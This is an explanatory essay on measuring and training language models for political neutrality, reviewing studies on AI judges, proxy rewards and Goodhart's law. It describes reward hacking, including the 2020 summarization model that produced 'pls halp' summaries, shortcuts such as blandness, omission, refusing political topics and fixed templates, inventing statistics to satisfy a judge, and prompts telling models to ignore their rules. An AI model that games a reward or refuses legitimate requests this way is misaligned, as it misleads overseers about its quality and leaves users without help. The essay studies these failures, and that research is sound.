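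**People and AI judges.** Different judges can give the same answers different scores. Hall writes in *AI's Political Architecture* that AI models often rate political bias differently than Americans do. In Vetto's test, the strictest of the four judges passed Grok 62% of the time and the most generous 80%, but all four ranked the models in the same order.

### A proper comparison

Researchers could separate these causes by collecting one set of texts and applying every measure to it, including a reporter's labels, ratings from several AI judges and the approval of people on each side. They would fix the version of each model and use the same system prompt and length limit, then repeat the test with other limits, wordings and languages. Rozado came closest, applying four measures to the same models, though not always to the same texts. But the results were then averaged, which hides disagreements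 between the measures.

The researchers would also have to apply each measure twice, because a measure that gives inconsistent results can't agree well with any other. If two measures each correlate at 0.6 with their own repeated scores, they will correlate with each other at only about 0.6 even if they capture exactly the same thing, so a correlation of 0.5 between them would be strong agreement. If each correlated at 0.95 with its own repeated scores, a correlation of 0.5 between them would mean that they mostly measured different things.

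Four models are too few to tell whether the measures agree. Researchers could add older versions and models instructed to lean left or right, and include texts whose slant they had set in advance, such as summaries with one side's facts removed. They should report each issue separately so opposite leans don't cancel out.

None of the seven rankings is based on how models summarize news articles supplied by the testers. For that task, the testers would have to give every model the same articles and show them to the scorers too.

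## What happens when a model is trained on a measure of neutrality?

A measure of neutrality can rank finished models fairly well and still be a bad training target. In a comparison of models, the measure's mistakes do little harm if they are small on average or affect every model alike. But training pushes a model toward whatever text scores highest, and a text can score highest either because it is neutral or because the measure is wrong about it.

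Write the measure as a sum:

proxy = neutrality + error

Neutrality is what the developer wants and can't observe directly. Error is everything else that moves the score. Suppose somebody knew both for the four summaries of the council's vote on the crisis team, on a scale where 10 is perfectly neutral:

| Summary | Neutrality | Error | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, plain and complete | 8 | −1 | 7 |
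| B, plain and selective | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| C, one sentence for each side | 5 | +4 | 9 |
| D, shared facts only | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Average | 5 | 0 | 5 |

This proxy is good enough for many assessments, since its average is exactly right and its correlation with neutrality is 0.68. But training that makes the highest-scoring summary more likely will teach the model to write C, which scores highest because the proxy overrates it the most, even though it is three points less neutral than A.

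Suppose a summary's proxy score is the sum of its neutrality and an error, which are independent and normally distributed, with equal variance. The proxy's correlation with neutrality is then about 0.71, but on average only half of a high-scoring summary's lead over the average comes from neutrality. For summaries that score 4 points above average, on average 2 of those points come from neutrality and 2 from error.

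Training on a measure of neutrality can make the measure less reliable, because the model's writing changes and the measure then scores kinds of text that nobody had seen when they checked it. This is one form of Goodhart's law. The measure's errors may also all favor one political side, as with the reward models of Fulay and colleagues, which leaned left even after training only on facts.

A model that is learning to raise a neutrality score has some obvious shortcuts:

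| Shortcut | What the model might write about the vote | A reward that would encourage it |
|---|---|---|
| Blandness | "The council adjusted its public safety budget." | Points for calm wording |
| Omission | The vote and nothing else | Points for text that a classifier can't place on the left or right |
| Refusal | "I can't summarise a contested political decision." | Points for showing no slant, whether or not the answer helps |
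| A fixed template | "Some say the team saves lives, while others say the police need the money." | Points for mentioning both sides |

Blocking one shortcut can push the model towards another. For example, requiring a minimum number of facts rules out D, but the model can meet that requirement with facts that matter to neither side.

### Summaries that only a reward model could like

The classic demonstration of this problem is from 2020, and its models were far weaker than today's. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had people choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. The OpenAI team trained a reward model on about 64,000 such choices, then trained a language model to raise this reward:

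R = r − β × log(p_new / p_old)

Here r is the reward model's score, and p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model give to the summary. The second term, called the KL penalty, penalizes the trained model for writing things that the starting model would hardly ever write, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

With a suitable penalty, the method worked well. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

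The team then weakened the penalty in steps, using an earlier version of the reward model, and had people judge the results. The summaries got better at first, then worse, and eventually a higher predicted score meant a summary that people liked less. For example, one Reddit user had complained that the landlord hadn't fixed a broken fridge. The summary of that post began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ended "pls halp". Summaries of posts about gymnastics, a roommate's rent and a secretive girlfriend had nearly the same form.

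The team's tests of its reward models suggest where that ending came from. Stiennon and colleagues added "What should I do?" to good summaries of posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The smaller reward model scored the version with the question higher 66% of the time. An error like this has little effect when a tester compares ordinary summaries, but a model trained on the reward model's scores can learn to add such questions routinely.

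Older measures also became less useful as the models changed. Word overlap with a reference summary agreed with people's choices about 57% of the time for models trained by imitation, but about 50%, no better than chance, for a model trained on human feedback.

People compared the summaries directly, independently of the reward model. Without those comparisons, the team would have seen only rising scores. Anyone reading the summaries would notice "pls halp", but a reward for neutrality could fail much less visibly, since a summary that leaves out one side's best fact can be fluent and pleasant to read.

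### Repairing the proxy during training

One response is to stop training before the decline, correct the proxy and then resume. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested this on writing short stories and planning AI safety experiments, two tasks without an answer key. They trained a small model against a proxy of about its own strength, and used a stronger model in place of a human expert, whose time is scarce. At intervals, the stronger model wrote detailed comments on the small model's latest work, and Ye and Benton used these to update the proxy.

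They measured success against the improvement they got by training directly on the expert's scores:

| Method | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed proxy | 8% | 39% |
| Rewriting the proxy's instructions | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert gradings | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Retraining the proxy on the expert's comments | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

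A proxy retrained on the expert's scores without the comments was much easier to exploit. This is encouraging for neutrality, because a rater's comment such as "leaves out the response times" gives more guidance than a score of "4 out of 10". Ye and Benton also found it hard to correct a model once it had learned to exploit its proxy, so a developer has to check for this during training as well as at the end.

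The check wasn't independent, because the expert that gave the feedback also gave the final scores. A score of 100% means only that the method matched training on the expert, and the expert had exploitable errors. When Ye and Benton trained on its scores for too long, the learner's output lost its variety. Human experts on neutrality would also have political views that affected their judgments. New comments from both sides could correct a proxy that had drifted towards one of them, but not a mistake that both sides shared.

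### Rewarding a classifier's doubt

Researchers have also trained or steered models towards neutrality itself. An early attempt by Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Political Bias in Language Models Through Reinforced Calibration*, used GPT-2, a model from 2019 that could do little more than continue a text. They trained a classifier on news articles from ten US outlets, each with its outlet's label, liberal or conservative. As GPT-2 wrote, their program adjusted its choice of words to raise

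reward = −log(p)

where p is the probability of whichever label the classifier thinks more likely. The reward is 0.69 when the classifier is split 50–50 and 0.11 when it is 90% sure.

Text therefore earns the highest reward when the classifier can't categorize it. A balanced report might qualify, but so might a weather forecast or a paragraph that mixes the house styles of Fox News and NPR.

The team tested the results with a second classifier of a different design. Because it was trained on the same articles and labels, it could make the same mistakes as the first, including recognising outlets instead of slant, a problem Baly and colleagues had found in a similar classifier. People's ratings provided more independent evidence. People also found less bias in the adjusted texts and no loss of readability.

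The classifier-based score also measured only how political lean differed between sets of texts, such as those GPT-2 wrote about people with men's names and those it wrote about everyone. If GPT-2 had leaned equally far left whatever the name, place or topic, the score would have been zero, the best possible.

### Three hundred expert examples

Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Neutral Point-of-View Generation with Data- and Parameter-Efficient RL*, based their reward on human ratings. Four writers at Google wrote 300 answers, some neutral and some deliberately one-sided, to questions on 89 controversial topics, and criticised each other's drafts. Three to five trained raters then scored each answer from 0 to 5 against a version of Wikipedia's neutrality policy.

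The team trained a reward model on all 300 examples. It had PaLM 2, an older Google model, imitate the 132 best ones, and then trained it further to raise the reward. The team tested each version with 1,190 new questions:

| Version (all with written instructions) | Neutral answers on the 89 training topics | Neutral answers on 30 new topics |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80.6% | 79.7% |
| After imitation | 96.9% | 97.7% |
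| After imitation and reward | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| After reward only | 83.6% | 84.3% |

Over all the questions, the reward raised the share of neutral answers from 97.06%, the score of the strongest baseline, to 99.08%, a difference of about 24 answers out of 1,190. Imitation accounted for most of the total improvement, and the reward had little effect without it. The reward had a larger effect on quality. The share of answers with supporting details rose from 60% to 85%, and the share that avoided oversimplifying rose from 69% to 91%.

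The measure of success was only partly independent of the training. Gemini 1.5 judged the answers using its own written instructions, not the reward model. But Hoffmann and colleagues checked this judge against the same 300 examples that had trained the reward model. It classified 95% of them correctly. A 5% error rate would affect about 60 of the 1,190 final answers, more than twice the gain from 97% to 99%. No panel of people rated these answers blind.

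The judge for supporting details looked for specific facts and figures, and nobody reported checking whether they were true. A model could raise its score for supporting details by inventing a statistic.

The 99% also depends on the definition. The paper leaves out topics with a scientific consensus and, unlike Wikipedia, gives widespread moral or spiritual arguments the same weight as scientific ones. In its example about gerrymandering (drawing electoral districts to favour a party), the answer from before training with the reward gives each side's view in one sentence, and the answer from after training gives each in half a sentence. This form suits a contested question of values, but a news summary written this way would look like C.

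### Rewarding equal treatment

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B, a small model from Alibaba, to treat the two sides alike. They call the method Political Consistency Training and used about 1,000 prompts.

Half of the prompts asked how good or bad something was, and an AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rewarded direct and substantial help. The other half were open, such as "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi". For each of these topics, Gemini had written two answers that seemed neutral, but one subtly favoured the left and the other the right. The judge rated where the model's answer fell between them.

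Phan and colleagues expected either reward to backfire on its own. A model rewarded only for balance would learn to hedge and refuse, while one rewarded only for helpfulness would adopt whatever slant the prompt suggested. They mixed the two kinds of prompt, and for the open ones they multiplied points for balance by points for helpfulness:

| | Useless answer (0) | Fence-sitting answer (1) | Helpful answer (3) |
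|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (4) | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Mildly slanted (2) | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Strongly slanted (1) | 0 | 1 | 3 |

This removes most of the benefit of refusals and empty templates. But it also means that a helpful answer with a mild slant scores higher (6 points) than a perfectly balanced one that avoids taking a position (4 points).

The test used a different judge, GPT-5.5, to compare answers about 50 pairs of opposing subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. Qwen's score for similar tone and framing rose from 21% to 62%, and its score for helpfulness rose from 52% to 95%. The best of the leading models tested, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47% and 88%. On Anthropic's Paired Prompts, which was not used in training, Qwen rose from 82% to 98%.

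These checks are more independent than most because both the judge and the prompts changed. But GPT-5.5 used the same list of 38 techniques of slant as the training judge, and all the judges were AI models. The judges also differed in strictness. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the trained model 45% for tone and framing instead of 62%. It is unknown whether readers on either side would notice the improvement.

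Phan and colleagues also had the model choose between US policy proposals, a task their training did not target. On an axis where Kamala Harris is at −9.6 and Donald Trump at +9.7, the model moved from −8.1 before training to −5.0 after. Its writing had become more even-handed, but when forced to choose, it still chose mostly like a Democrat.

The weak point is the pair of slanted answers used to define the middle. Phan and colleagues checked that the two were easy to tell apart and leaned in the intended directions, but not that they leaned equally far. On a scale where 0 is neutral, if the left-wing answer is at −2 and the right-wing one at +6, the midpoint is +2, and training will reward a slant to the right. They acknowledge that the model would inherit any such asymmetry.

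### Rewarding written traits

Anthropic's character training rewards Claude for showing traits that are written down, such as giving no sign of being conservative or liberal. Outsiders can read and criticise a written trait much more easily than a reward model's weights. But a model can satisfy this trait by saying very little about politics, so the training also needs traits that require useful answers.

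Anthropic's main check, Paired Prompts, measures something different from the traits, though the usual judge is also a Claude model. Outside tests are more independent, but their results disagree. Phan and colleagues scored Claude Opus 4.7 at 90% on Paired Prompts but only 39% on their own measure of tone and framing. When Stray and colleagues used human raters, the gap in approval between the sides was only half as large for Claude as for GPT. All these scores come from finished models, so they don't show how much the character training contributed.

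Phan and colleagues isolated the effect of Anthropic's system prompt by running Opus 4.7 with and without it. The prompt made Claude's answers more balanced, partly by making them more guarded. The score for tone and framing rose from 39% to 51%, while helpfulness fell from 64% to 52%, leaving the average almost unchanged.

### Is a flatter summary more neutral?

Training can change a summary's tone even when nobody is trying to make it neutral. Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026), in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, trained two small models on human preferences about summaries of Reddit posts and news articles. They then measured how widely the summaries varied in sentiment, from negative to positive:

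| Training | β (strength of the KL penalty) | Variance of sentiment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | – | 0.210 | – |
| Human feedback | 0.05 | 0.184 | −12% |
| Human feedback | 0.10 | 0.121 | −42% |
| Human feedback | 0.20 | 0.073 | −65% |

These figures come from sentiment classifiers. In a small independent check, three people compared 50 pairs of summaries and also judged those from models trained on human feedback to be flatter.

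Krasitskii and colleagues attribute about 82% of the pressure against emotional words to the KL penalty, but their figures don't establish this. The 82% appears to be the share of the penalty's own effect that was negative, and the corresponding share for the reward model was 58%. The direction of the result is also puzzling, because the penalty keeps a model close to its starting point, which was the more emotional version. A strong enough penalty should therefore preserve the emotion. They also suggest, more plausibly, that mild language is the safer way to please all raters when they disagree about strong language.

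The study measured tone, not political slant, and a sentence with a neutral tone can still be slanted. For example, "Last year an officer shot and killed a man during a mental health call" could be flattened to "A mental health call last year ended in a death." The second version is calm and true, but it leaves out who killed the man, which helps the opponents of the crisis team. Phan and colleagues list this kind of euphemism as a technique of slant.

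A flatter tone is an improvement when the emotion came from the reporter. Replacing "raids the police budget" with "moves $4 million from the police budget" removes no facts. Systems such as NeutraSum aim for calm wording, but a reward for calmness can't distinguish emotion added by a loaded verb from emotion that comes from the event itself, such as a shooting.

### Correcting a summary without retraining

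A developer can avoid some of these problems by having the model revise each summary instead of changing its weights. Panchagnula, Coburn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models*, using transcripts of 100 videos of congressional speeches. Five small models wrote summaries of about 100 words, and another model, Qwen-3-32B, scored the summaries' neutrality from 1 to 5.

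The summaries averaged 4.24 with a plain request and 1.72 when the request pushed for a partisan slant. (The paper's abstract gives 2.14 for the partisan requests, but the five models' scores average 1.72.) The next test used more forceful instructions that told the models to ignore their rules. Each model wrote a draft, listed the draft's loaded language and partisan framing, and rewrote the summary using that list and the transcript. The average rose from 2.47 for the drafts to 4.49 for the final versions. When the model also had to set out the arguments for and against before drafting, the average rose from 3.47 to 4.56.

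The models didn't grade themselves, but the only judge checked for much the same faults that the models had just been told to remove. Panchagnula and colleagues leave human ratings to future work. The judge scored neutrality by whether a summary endorsed a partisan viewpoint, which summary B doesn't do. A separate coverage score might detect B's omissions, but it wouldn't show which side they hurt.

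A single revision also optimizes for the proxy less than thousands of training steps do, so an error in the model's self-criticism is less likely to become a habit. But the method overrides the user's request. A speechwriter who asked for the case against a bill would get a balanced summary instead.
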